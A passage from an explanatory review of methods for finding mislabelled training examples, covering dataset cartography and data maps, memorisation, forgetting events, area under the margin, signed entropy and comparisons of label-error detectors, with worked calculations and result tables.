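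The effect on scores for that half depended on the scoring rule. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo accepted both the old and new labels. It rose less, from 64.3% to 65.3%, when Guo scored only images with a new label and accepted only that label, because the model also lost credit for matching wrong labels. Under this stricter rule, none of the top ten models moved more than two places in the ranking.

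Label errors can also hide a model's real mistakes, because developers may blame its last few wrong answers on the labels. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular tests to remove errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still made mistakes on simple tasks, including primary-school mathematics problems.

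## How does dataset cartography sort examples into easy, ambiguous and hard?

Dataset cartography follows a model while it trains on the examples being assessed, whereas confident learning compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples. After each epoch, dataset cartography records the probability that the model gives to each example's label. This probability is usually high early on for a dog labelled "dog", but may still be low several epochs later for a dog labelled "cat". Swayamdipta and colleagues summarised each example's probabilities as two numbers, confidence and variability, and plotted the whole dataset on those axes to make what they call a data map.

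Cartography can use predictions on training examples, even though the model may memorise their labels, because it averages over all the epochs. A model that has memorised a wrong label by the fifth epoch may have given it a low probability in the first two, which lowers the average.

### Confidence, variability and correctness

Confidence is the mean probability of the recorded label across epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. If $p_e$ is the probability after epoch $e$ and $E$ is the number of epochs, then

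$$\text{confidence } \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad \text{variability } \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e-\hat{\mu}\right)^2}.$$

A coarser measure, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the recorded label has the highest probability of all the labels. The table shows three invented examples from a task with two possible labels:

| Probability after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region of the map |
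|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 5/5 | Easy-to-learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2/5 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0/5 | Hard-to-learn |

For the second example, the five probabilities add up to 2.6, so the mean is 0.52. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.388. Dividing by five gives 0.078, and the square root of that is 0.28.

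A data map has variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical one. The first example is at the top left, the third at the bottom left, and the second far to the right, about halfway up. On most maps the points form a curve that bulges to the right. They do so partly because probabilities with a mean of $\hat{\mu}$ can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{\hat{\mu}(1-\hat{\mu})}$. That limit is 0.5 for a confidence of 0.5, but only about 0.2 for a confidence of 0.96 or 0.05.

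Variability ignores the order of the epochs. An example whose probability climbs steadily through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.50 and a variability of 0.28, which puts it almost exactly where the second example is, even though its probability never fell. The model may have slowly learned a correct label or memorised a wrong one, and the map doesn't show which.

### What the regions contain

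Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four English datasets with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. They included WinoGrande, the fill-in-the-blank puzzles described earlier, and SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs. For each SNLI pair, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Most examples in each dataset were easy to learn. WinoGrande had fewer hard-to-learn examples than SNLI, perhaps because its makers had checked the labels more rigorously.

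The names of the regions describe how the model behaved, so a hard-to-learn example may have a right or a wrong label. Both WinoGrande sentences quoted earlier, one with a wrong label and one with two plausible answers, came from the hard-to-learn region. The ambiguous region also contains wrong labels. In one sentence there, Kayla dated many more people at once than Betty because one of the two women was in an exclusive relationship. The recorded answer is Kayla, but it should be Betty.

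Examples in the "ambiguous" region of a data map are not necessarily ones on which people disagree. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the map with human agreement on a part of SNLI where five people had labelled each example. People agreed most on examples with high model confidence and often disagreed on those with low confidence. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement.

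### Training on one region at a time

To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on a third of each dataset. They chose the third with the highest variability (the most ambiguous), the third with the lowest confidence (the hardest), or a random third. The first two selections can overlap, since an example can have both low confidence and high variability.

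"Dataset Cartography" tested each model on examples from the dataset it was trained on and on an out-of-distribution test. The two other datasets were MultiNLI, which is like SNLI but covers more kinds of text, and QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Dataset | Same dataset: all data | Same dataset: most ambiguous third | Out of distribution: all data | Out of distribution: random third | Out of distribution: most ambiguous third |
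|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WinoGrande | 79.7% | 78.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| SNLI | 92.0% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI | 90.2% | 90.1% | 65.0% | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| QNLI | 93.7% | 93.8% | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.9% |

For all four datasets, models trained on the most ambiguous third did better out of distribution than models trained on the whole dataset, and lost at most one point on the dataset's own test. The 1.6-point gain for WinoGrande is weak evidence by itself, because it amounts to about seven of the 424 questions in the out-of-distribution test, an older set of similar puzzles. The QNLI gain is more convincing because its out-of-distribution test has over 5,000 questions. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are each the best of three runs rather than an average, and both datasets use the same out-of-distribution test.

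On WinoGrande, a model trained on the hardest third of the examples also did well, scoring 87.2% out of distribution and 77.9% on the dataset's own test. A model trained on the third with the highest confidence scored 83.9% and 69.4%, worse on both than a model trained on a random third.

Easy examples are still necessary. When Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the WinoGrande selection to the most ambiguous 17%, the model did no better than guessing, even when they restarted training with different random seeds. Models trained normally on random selections of that size. When they replaced a tenth of the ambiguous selection with easy examples, the model learned and scored higher on WinoGrande's own test than one trained on a random selection of the same size. Adding many more easy examples lowered the score again. The best mixture for a small dataset remained an open question.

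Two later studies got much worse results from hard examples. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) repeated the SNLI experiment with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model. On SNLI's own test, DistilRoBERTa scored 90% after training on all the data, 89% with the most ambiguous third and 88% with a random third, but only 59% with the hardest third. RoBERTa-large had scored 92% with the third that was hardest for that model. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect that wrong labels partly caused the low score. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, since both models were trained on examples from the same dataset.

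Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, trained RoBERTa-large on only 4,000 examples at a time. They combined SNLI with two harder natural language inference datasets, ANLI and WANLI, and used fixed confidence thresholds to divide the examples into four groups. The lowest group, called "impossible", contained examples with a confidence of 0.25 or less. A model trained on easy and medium examples scored 86% on SNLI, while one trained on hard and impossible examples scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three labels.

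Selecting hard examples with a fixed cut-off is much stricter than taking the hardest third of SNLI. Most of SNLI is easy for RoBERTa-large, so the hardest third, over 180,000 examples, probably includes many that the model usually labels correctly.

Harder examples did help on ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool models. Training on medium and hard examples gave a score of 39.1% there, compared with 36.9% for easy and medium ones. Snijders and colleagues found that impossible examples from SNLI and WANLI were more likely to have wrong labels or no clear answer. Those from ANLI more often required difficult reasoning, such as working out from a baseball player's date of birth whether he is in his forties.

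### How many label errors does a data map find?

Many hard-to-learn examples looked mislabelled, so Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence could identify label errors. They flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, about 400, and retrained RoBERTa-large. They flipped only easy-to-learn examples because, with two possible answers, flipping a label that was already wrong would have corrected it. The flipped examples moved down the map to lower confidence, and some also moved right to higher variability.

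They then trained a simple classifier to separate flipped labels from untouched ones using only confidence, which amounted to a cut-off on the vertical axis of the map. On a test with equal numbers of flipped and untouched labels, it made no mistakes. A version that used only variability did much worse, with an F1 score of 70%.

Next, they applied the cut-off to the original maps, which had no flipped labels. It flagged 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000. Two of the researchers relabelled a random sample from each dataset without seeing the recorded labels or the classifier's decisions. Each sample was meant to have 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples and 4% of the unflagged ones were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label.

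Swayamdipta and colleagues did not estimate the recall, but their SNLI figures allow a rough calculation:

| | Examples | Share faulty in the sample | Estimated number faulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 15,000 | 76% | 11,400 |
| Not flagged | 485,000 | 4% | 19,400 |
| Total | 500,000 | | 30,800 |

By this calculation, the cut-off caught 11,400 of 30,800 faulty examples, a recall of about 37%. There are so many unflagged examples that even a 4% fault rate among them means the cut-off missed more faulty examples than it caught.

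The 4% is also the least certain number in the calculation, because it comes from two examples out of 50. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 14%. The cut-off would have missed about 4,900 faulty examples at 1%, for a recall of 70%, and about 68,000 at 14%, for a recall of 14%.

For WinoGrande, 67% of flagged and 13% of unflagged examples were faulty. That implies the classifier caught about 21 faulty examples and missed about 5,200, a recall of less than 1%. Even if only 5% of the unflagged examples were faulty, the recall would be about 1%. The details of this check are unclear, since the paper describes a sample of 50 from each group, but the classifier had flagged only 31 WinoGrande examples in total. The recall is low either way, because at most 31 of several thousand faulty examples could have been flagged.

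This result probably differs from the perfect score on flipped labels because the researchers flipped the labels of easy examples. When an easy example has the wrong label, what the model has learned points to the other answer, so its confidence in the given label falls very low. A cut-off that fits such cases will miss errors on sentences that are hard for the model even when correctly labelled.

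*Annotation Error Detection* (2022), an independent comparison of 18 methods on nine text datasets, found a similar gap between artificial and real errors. One of the methods ranks examples by data-map confidence. Its average precision would be 1 if every wrong label came ahead of every right one, and close to the dataset's error rate if the order were random. The method scored 0.98 on travel enquiries with about 5% of labels randomly changed. On the six datasets with human errors, it scored between 0.14 (names in news articles) and 0.66, with 0.25 on film reviews.

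These low scores are still better than chance, since only 2% of the film reviews and 5% of the names had known errors. The scores may also be somewhat too low, because people had looked for errors in those two datasets mainly among examples that other methods had flagged. A newly discovered error would therefore count as a false alarm.

The other methods had the same difficulty with real errors. Data-map confidence performed about as well overall as methods that need cross-validation, and it required only one round of training, whereas cross-validation here required ten.

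Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*, provide another check on missed errors. They took tweets labelled only by country of origin and trained one classifier per country to decide whether a tweet would be acceptable in that country's dialect. For the Egyptian classifier, they labelled tweets from other countries as unacceptable. Many of those labels are wrong because the same sentence can sound natural in several countries.

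Speakers from six countries judged samples of these supposedly unacceptable tweets, grouped by correctness. They found 261 (84%) of the 311 tweets that the model had got wrong at least once during the recorded part of training to be acceptable. They also found 12 (20%) of the 60 tweets with perfect correctness to be acceptable.

That 20% matters because nearly all the tweets had perfect correctness. For Egypt, only 3,046 tweets (7.2%) did not. If 20% of the other 39,000 or so were mislabelled, they would contain nearly 8,000 wrong labels. Flagging every tweet with imperfect correctness would then find less than 30% of the errors, even if every flagged tweet were mislabelled. This estimate is rough because the Egyptian speaker judged only ten tweets with perfect correctness, but it suggests that most wrong labels can be in the region that looks clean.

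In preliminary experiments, Swayamdipta and colleagues retrained on WinoGrande without the examples they had flagged as noise and saw no large change in performance. They attribute this to how little noise there was. If the recall estimate is right, most of the noise was still in the dataset, so the experiment can't show what removing all of it would have done.

### Different models draw different maps

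A data map describes a dataset as one model learned it. Even the same model produces slightly different maps when trained from different random seeds. Across five such runs on WinoGrande, the correlation between runs averaged at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. The map is therefore broadly stable, but an example near the edge of a region can fall in a different region in another run.

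Changing the model has a larger effect. BERT-large, an older model, produced a WinoGrande map with the same general shape as RoBERTa-large's but placed some examples in different regions. Much simpler models produced SNLI maps with less distinct regions.

In *FTFT*, Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) measured the effect of mapping the data with one model and training another on the selected examples. They mapped MultiNLI with several models, then trained DeBERTaV3-Large, a stronger model, on the most ambiguous third from each map. They tested it out of distribution on the three rounds of ANLI, and the table gives the average of the three scores. The compute figures include drawing the map and are relative to training DeBERTaV3-Large on all the data.

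| Model that drew the map | Total cost | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (all data) | 100% | 91% | 49.0% |
| TinyBERT | 101% | 89% | 36.8% |
| ELECTRA-Small | 105% | 91% | 42.6% |
| DeBERTaV3-Small | 114% | 91% | 49.3% |
| DeBERTaV3-Large | 200% | 91% | 49.0% |
| BERT-Large | 213% | 89% | 51.8% |

The two weakest models made poor maps. Du and colleagues attribute this to how fast the models learn. A weak model learns easy examples slowly, so their probabilities rise steadily over several epochs, and the resulting high standard deviation puts them in the ambiguous region. It never learns the difficult examples, which stay at the bottom left. A stronger model has learned the easy examples by the end of the first epoch, and the probabilities of the difficult ones rise instead. Scores on MultiNLI's own examples did not reveal the problem, since they stayed at about 90% whichever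 model made the map.

If the most ambiguous half and the hardest half of a dataset overlap almost completely, nearly half the examples belong to neither and count as easy. This share was 47% for the mid-sized DeBERTaV3-Base and under 20% for TinyBERT. Du and colleagues suggest checking it before training the larger model, because it can reveal a problem.

DeBERTaV3-Large did no better on ANLI when trained on the most ambiguous third of the data, according to its own map, than when trained on all of it. A stronger model may therefore not show the out-of-distribution gain that Swayamdipta and colleagues found. The comparison slightly favoured the full dataset, because Du and colleagues had chosen the training settings that worked best for it. Selecting examples with a map from BERT-Large, a weaker model, did give a gain of almost three points.

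The other practical limit is computation. The calculations are trivial because the model already computes the probabilities during training, but someone has to train a model on the whole dataset before selecting anything from it. The map adds almost no computation for someone who would have trained that model anyway, but it can double the total for someone who hoped to save computation by training on a third of the data.

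Two changes can reduce the computation required. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability measured over a shortened training run correlated well with variability over the full run. Du and colleagues used DeBERTaV3-Small to draw the map and then stopped training the large model early, which cut total computation to 52% of normal training with an ANLI score of 49.2%. They decided when to stop by checking scores on other out-of-distribution examples, so their method requires such examples.

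### Tagging, parsing and synthetic data

The original formulas apply to examples with one label, but many datasets have several labels per example. A tweet can express both joy and surprise, and a dataset for grammar may have a label for every word. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) extended data maps to three such tasks: labelling the emotions in a tweet, tagging each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on.

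If an example has $m$ recorded labels, tags or links $y_1, \dots, y_m$, they replace the single probability after epoch $e$ with an average:

$$\lambda_e = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} p_e(y_k \mid x).$$

Confidence and variability are then the mean and standard deviation of $\lambda_e$ across epochs. For tagging and parsing, one can also skip the average and map each word separately.

Averaging the probabilities of an example's labels can hide fluctuations. Suppose a tweet has two emotion labels, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after one epoch and 0.1 and 0.9 after the next. The average is 0.5 both times, so the variability is zero. Lago and colleagues suggest that this smoothing is why their emotion map lacked the usual curve. The average also covers only recorded labels, so a tweet that is missing a label can still have high confidence. Their version of correctness detects missing labels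 better because it uses the Jaccard similarity of the recorded and predicted labels, which falls when the model predicts a label that nobody recorded.

Lago and colleagues used these measures to compare human-written data with synthetic data from language models, and added a fourth task, rating film reviews on a five-point scale. *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* (2023) had earlier used data maps to compare human-written and synthetic navigation instructions. Lago and colleagues had openly available models from the Gemma, Llama, Olmo and Qwen families write both the examples and their labels, until each synthetic dataset was as large as the human one. They often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as they needed, largely because they discarded near-duplicates.

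They then trained RoBERTa on each dataset and compared the maps. For film reviews and part-of-speech tags, the map of data from Gemma 3 27B, the largest model, was much like the map of human data. Gemma's emotion data had almost no hard-to-learn examples. Its parsing data had no easy region, which suggests that the links were too inconsistent for a model to learn. Consistent with this, a parser trained on data from the 12B version of Gemma got 25% of words right, compared with 93% for one trained on human data.

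Asking the model for a particular kind of example did not reliably produce it. One set of instructions included easy, ambiguous and hard samples from the human map and told the model to write only ambiguous ones. Neither these instructions nor the simpler ones shifted the maps in a consistent direction.

The maps were broadly stable when Lago and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with three other models. However, whether a film review was easy or hard depended more on the model being trained when the review was synthetic than when a human wrote it. A map of synthetic data may therefore be a less reliable guide for training a different model.

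They also repeated the experiment of training on a third of each dataset. These are the scores for film reviews, first on the human-written test set and then on reviews from Yelp, a different source:

| Training data | Human-written | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 58% / 57% | 38% / 44% |
| Random third | 54% / 57% | 39% / 46% |
| Highest confidence | 57% / 57% | 20% / 23% |
| Highest correctness | 59% / 59% | 42% / 48% |

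Training on the most confident third of the human reviews worked nearly as well as training on the full set, but a model trained on the most confident third of the synthetic reviews did about as well as guessing among five ratings, possibly because those reviews were too alike or came mostly from one or two ratings. Selecting by correctness may give a more varied set, because correctness can take only a few values and many examples tie for the top score.

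The advantage of ambiguous examples reported in 2020 did not appear in these human datasets. Models trained on selections of harder or more variable film reviews scored at most 53% on Yelp, compared with 57% for training on the full set. For tagging and parsing, Lago and colleagues trained models on different thirds of the human data, and all of them did worse than models trained on the whole, both on the dataset's own test set and out of distribution.

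## Can these methods tell a wrong label from a hard or rare example?

These methods often can't tell them apart, because a model can give the assigned label a low probability throughout training whether the label is wrong, the example is rare or the correct label is disputed. Suppose three photographs labelled "dog" each have a data-map confidence of 0.1. The first shows a cat, and deleting it would improve the dataset. The second shows the dataset's only hairless dog, so deleting it would leave the model no hairless dogs to learn from. The third shows an animal, and experts disagree about whether it is a dog or a wolf.

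### Why models need to memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model has to memorise some odd-looking labels to reach the best possible accuracy. A class such as "bird" consists of many subgroups, for example one species seen from one angle. A few subgroups are common but many are rare, so some appear only once in a dataset of $n$ examples. Memorising that one example can improve accuracy on the whole subgroup if the subgroup makes up about $1/n$ of all cases, but it gains almost nothing if the example is an outlier that will hardly ever recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best strategy is to memorise both.

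Feldman calculates how much a method's error rate rises if it doesn't fit examples that are the only one from their subgroup. The calculation uses 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and not fitting those examples adds about 7 percentage points.

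The argument also covers some wrong labels. If the label on a one-off example is more likely to be right than any other label, a model does best to memorise it, even though some such labels will be wrong. If the dataset has many similar examples, the model can learn the right answer from their labels, so memorising a wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. Error detectors should therefore work best on mislabelled examples that have many correctly labelled neighbours.

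*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that it is unclear how well this theory applies to typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested it on real images. They measured how much a model memorises example $i$ by

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i).$$

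"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. An image's memorisation score is the difference in how often models predict its label when trained with and without it. If 95% of the models trained on a photograph predict its label, but only 25% of the others do, its score is 0.70. About 32% of the images scored at least 0.3, and these included wrong labels as well as unusual but correct examples. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random 32%, so the group was worth keeping despite its errors.

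The gap of 0.8 points is small, but Feldman and Zhang also found more direct evidence. For 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), at least one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points or more. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had an effect this large. Many other memorised examples may not help in this way, since *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that not all examples from rare subgroups noticeably affect any test example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

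This is a problem for confident learning because the examples it flags are largely those a model has to memorise to fit its training data.

### Forgetting events

One way to look for a difference is to follow each example more closely during training. Toneva and colleagues (2018) counted how often the model forgot each example. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) defines a forgetting event as a change from a correct classification after one epoch to an incorrect one after the next, so an example with the results right, right, wrong, right, wrong has two. In two datasets of small photographs, Toneva and colleagues found many examples that the model never forgot once it had learned them, and they could remove these without hurting accuracy.

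Forgetting events can miss the most obvious errors. If a clear picture of a dog has the label "cat", the model may predict "dog" in every early epoch. It never learns "cat", so it can't forget it, and the picture has zero forgetting events, just like an easy picture with the right label. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the epochs in which the prediction differs from the recorded label, which is the complement of correctness in dataset cartography. For each class, it fits two overlapping curves to the counts, one for labels that are probably right and one for those that are probably wrong. After 100 epochs, a count of 3 suggests an easy example with the right label, 97 an easy example with the wrong label, and 50 a hard example near the boundary between classes. But a correctly labelled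 picture of a hairless dog would also look like an obvious error if the model predicted "cat" 97 times.

### Area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly a model prefers the recorded label to its best alternative. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. *DynClean* (2025), which applies the method to text, gives the formula. If $z_k^{(e)}(x)$ is the logit of label $k$ for example $x$ at epoch $e$, $\tilde{y}$ is the recorded label and $E$ is the number of epochs, the area under the margin is

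$$\text{AUM}(x,\tilde{y}) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(z_{\tilde{y}}^{(e)}(x) - \max_{k \neq \tilde{y}} z_k^{(e)}(x)\right).$$

Suppose an image of a dog is labelled "cat", and over three epochs its "cat" logit is 1, 2 and 4, while its "dog" logit stays at 5. The margins, "cat" minus "dog", are −4, −3 and −1, which average about −2.7. The model is slowly memorising the "cat" label, but training on correctly labelled dogs keeps the "dog" logit high. A correctly labelled dog usually has a positive average margin.

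The method sets its cut-off using deliberately wrong labels. In a dataset of 10,000 photographs and nine classes, for example, it gives 1,000 random photographs the label of a made-up tenth class. It trains a model and uses the margin that 99% of these photographs fall below as the cut-off. It then restores the original labels, trains again and flags every photograph whose margin is below the cut-off. The made-up labels are all absurd, but a real error may be plausible, such as a wolf labelled "dog", so its margin could be above the cut-off and the method would miss it. The method can also flag a correctly labelled rare example.

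*DynClean* used this approach on text in which software had labelled names by looking them up in a knowledge base. The software had marked "Washington" as a person in a sentence where it was an organisation, and had missed "Tamil". *DynClean* set separate cut-offs for these two kinds of error. Removing the flagged labels raised F1 scores on human-labelled tests by 3.2% to 9.0%, but this gain doesn't show how many of the removed labels were wrong.

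### Forgetting on a second split

According to Daga and Ramu, simple counts of forgetting events do not distinguish rare examples from wrong labels. Maini, Garg, Lipton and Kolter (2022) tried to separate the two by training a model in two stages. The model first learns one part of the dataset, including its odd examples. It then continues training on the other part, while the researchers record when it forgets each example from the first.

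New data should contradict a wrong label more strongly than the correct label of a rare example. If the first part contains a dog labelled "cat", the second part will have plenty of similar dogs labelled "dog", and the model should soon go back to predicting "dog". For a correctly labelled hairless dog, the second part may have few similar animals with a different label, so the model should forget the correct label more slowly. The method is less suited to systematic errors, because the second part will reinforce the wrong label if it contains the same mistake.

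### Combining uncertainty with agreement

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, began with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11, while 50%, 40% and 10% give 0.94. In medical images, entropy fell steadily during training for most correctly labelled examples. It stayed high for mislabelled examples, but also for hard ones. Li and colleagues show a correctly labelled picture of a mole whose entropy curve is almost identical to that of a mole mislabelled as melanoma.

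They therefore made the entropy positive in epochs when the model's top prediction matches the recorded label and negative when it doesn't, then summed it over all epochs to get a score. A hard example may start with negative values and later gain positive ones, while a mislabelled example's values usually stay negative. The cut-off is the average score of examples with a fake label. Entropy is near zero whenever the model is certain, so the method works best when the model remains unsure about the mislabelled examples.

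Li and colleagues compared the score with ten other detectors, and the table shows some of the F1 results. They artificially changed some of the skin lesion labels, favouring classes that a model tends to confuse. The X-ray labels came from medical reports, and they checked these against the majority vote of five radiologists. CIFAR-100N is a set of small photographs that crowdworkers relabelled, getting about 40% wrong. SimiFeat compares each label with those of similar examples. The last row shows the F1 score for flagging every label, calculated from the noise rates.

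| Detector | Skin lesions, 10% changed | Skin lesions, 50% changed | Chest X-rays | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Signed entropy | 48% | 80% | 84% | 81% |
| Area under the margin | 43% | 71% | 80% | 75% |
| LEMON | 31% | 67% | 79% | 78% |
| SimiFeat | 39% | 46% | 70% | 79% |
| Confident learning | 38% | 43% | 69% | 68% |
| Flagging everything | 18% | 67% | – | 57% |

Signed entropy did best in every column. Removing the sign lowered the F1 score for skin lesions with 10% of labels changed from 48% to 35%. But even 48% is low. If precision and recall were equal, just over half of the flagged labels would be correct. Li and colleagues don't report how many of these were hard or rare examples.

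### Models that ignore suspicious examples

All these detectors use a model that is itself learning from wrong labels. Standard training minimises the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label, so the examples with the lowest probabilities have the strongest effect. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, tested two losses that reverse this priority. Blurry loss is

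$$-p^{\gamma}\ln p,$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting above zero. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, training pushes the model away from any recorded label with a probability below about 14%. Piecewise-zero loss ignores an example completely while its probability is below a chosen cut-off, such as 2%. Pellegrino and colleagues used ordinary training for the first epoch before switching to it, because a new model gives low probabilities to right labels too.

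Pellegrino and colleagues randomly changed labels in four image datasets and used confident learning to find the changed labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, piecewise-zero loss raised the F1 score from 71% to 80% when 40% of the labels were wrong, but only from 50% to 51% when 10% were. An older robust loss also reached 80% when 40% were wrong. The comparison favours the new losses because the researchers used the known errors to choose the new losses' best settings for each noise rate, but gave the older losses their recommended settings. When area under the margin was the detector, piecewise-zero loss raised the score from 75% to 88% at 10% noise but lowered it from 92% to 89% at 40%.

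Neither loss distinguishes a wrong label from a correct label on a rare example. If the model ignores the hairless dog because it gives the label a low probability, it can't learn that the label is right, and the detector will probably flag the example.

### Would a second run flag the same examples?

Before deleting examples with low scores, it helps to know whether the scores would still be low if the same model were trained again. Daga and Ramu fine-tuned two image models, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, on about 1,400 retinal scans and about 5,100 bird photographs. They trained each model ten times on the same images, changing only the random elements of training, and estimated how quickly it forgot each image.

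The rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.37 to 0.59, depending on the model and dataset. An earlier version of the study reported correlations near zero and concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. Daga and Ramu withdrew that result after finding that their code had matched images by list position, even though each run used a different selection of images in a different order.

The two models' results were less correlated with each other, at 0.30 for the scans and 0.19 for the birds. The tenth of images that each model forgot most readily overlapped by about 45% for the scans and 25% for the birds, compared with 10% by chance. Deleting one model's worst tenth would therefore remove many images that are not in the other model's worst tenth.

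Averaging several runs gives a steadier score. If the correlation between single runs is $r$ and the differences between them are random, a standard formula puts the correlation between two averages of $k$ runs each at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r$ = 0.45, averaging five runs raises the correlation to about 0.80 but takes five times the compute. Averaging doesn't make the score a better test of whether a label is wrong, since a rare example can get a low score in every run.

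Rare examples are not always hard, however. The smallest class of retinal scans had 19 training images, and once ResNet-18 had learned them, it never forgot 88% of them on average. The rarer classes had been sampled more often during training to compensate for their small size. Among the birds, where class sizes were similar, the model most often forgot species with close lookalikes, such as the California gull, and never forgot distinctive ones such as the blue jay.

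### Comparing the detectors

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison, covering images, text, tables and time series. It tested four detectors on data with 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels changed. SimiFeat was best at finding the changed labels, closely followed by CINCER, which uses margins and can also ask an expert about suspicious labels. Confident learning was the worst of the four.

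The scoring makes these results hard to interpret. Goswami and colleagues used a weighted F1 score, which also gives credit for recognising correct labels, and most labels are correct. A detector that flagged nothing would score about 97%, 85% and 45% at the three noise rates, an average of 76%. When labels were changed uniformly at random, area under the margin averaged between 73% and 76% on each of the 16 datasets in the results, so these scores are little evidence that it found the errors. SimiFeat scored higher than a detector that flags nothing on 13 of the 16 datasets, while confident learning did so on only two.

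Confident learning's poor result may also reflect the models behind it. Goswami and colleagues tuned their detectors and models only lightly. When they left the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, unchanged and removed everything confident learning flagged, the score of a model trained on the rest fell from 74% to 46%, so the method must have discarded many useful examples. Pellegrino and colleagues used a model that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With that model, confident learning found random errors with an F1 score of 74% even when only 10% of labels were wrong.

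*Data filtering methods for training language models* compares confident learning with dataset cartography on three Russian text datasets. It reports the F1 score of a model trained on all the data, on the data left after filtering, and on the data left after removing the same number of examples at random:

| Dataset and method | Removed | All data | After filtering | After random removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
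| Emotions, confident learning | 3.8% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Emotions, cartography | 9.3% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Acceptability, confident learning | 18.4% | 66.4% | 62.6% | 61.0% |
| Acceptability, cartography | 14.5% | 66.4% | 64.4% | 63.0% |
| Entailment, confident learning | 35.5% | 64.4% | 65.8% | 52.3% |
| Entailment, cartography | 11.0% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 58.5% |

Only one of the six filters improved the model, by 1.3 points. This was a single run on about 290 test examples, so the gain could easily be chance. Filtering usually beat random removal, but this doesn't show that the removed labels were wrong, and nobody checked them by hand.

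Filtering can disproportionately remove examples of a minority class. In the acceptability dataset, people judged whether sentences were acceptable Russian. Most of the sentences were acceptable, yet 82% of the examples that confident learning removed and 94% of those that cartography removed had the label "unacceptable". Those "unacceptable" examples may have been labelling errors or correct examples of the less common class.

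### Artificial errors and real ones

As with data maps, how well these other detectors find artificial errors doesn't reliably predict how well they will find real ones. Changing labels at random is easy and lets researchers know exactly which labels are wrong, but it mostly produces obvious mistakes. Goswami and colleagues found that detectors had more trouble when the chance of an error depended on the true class or on the example itself.

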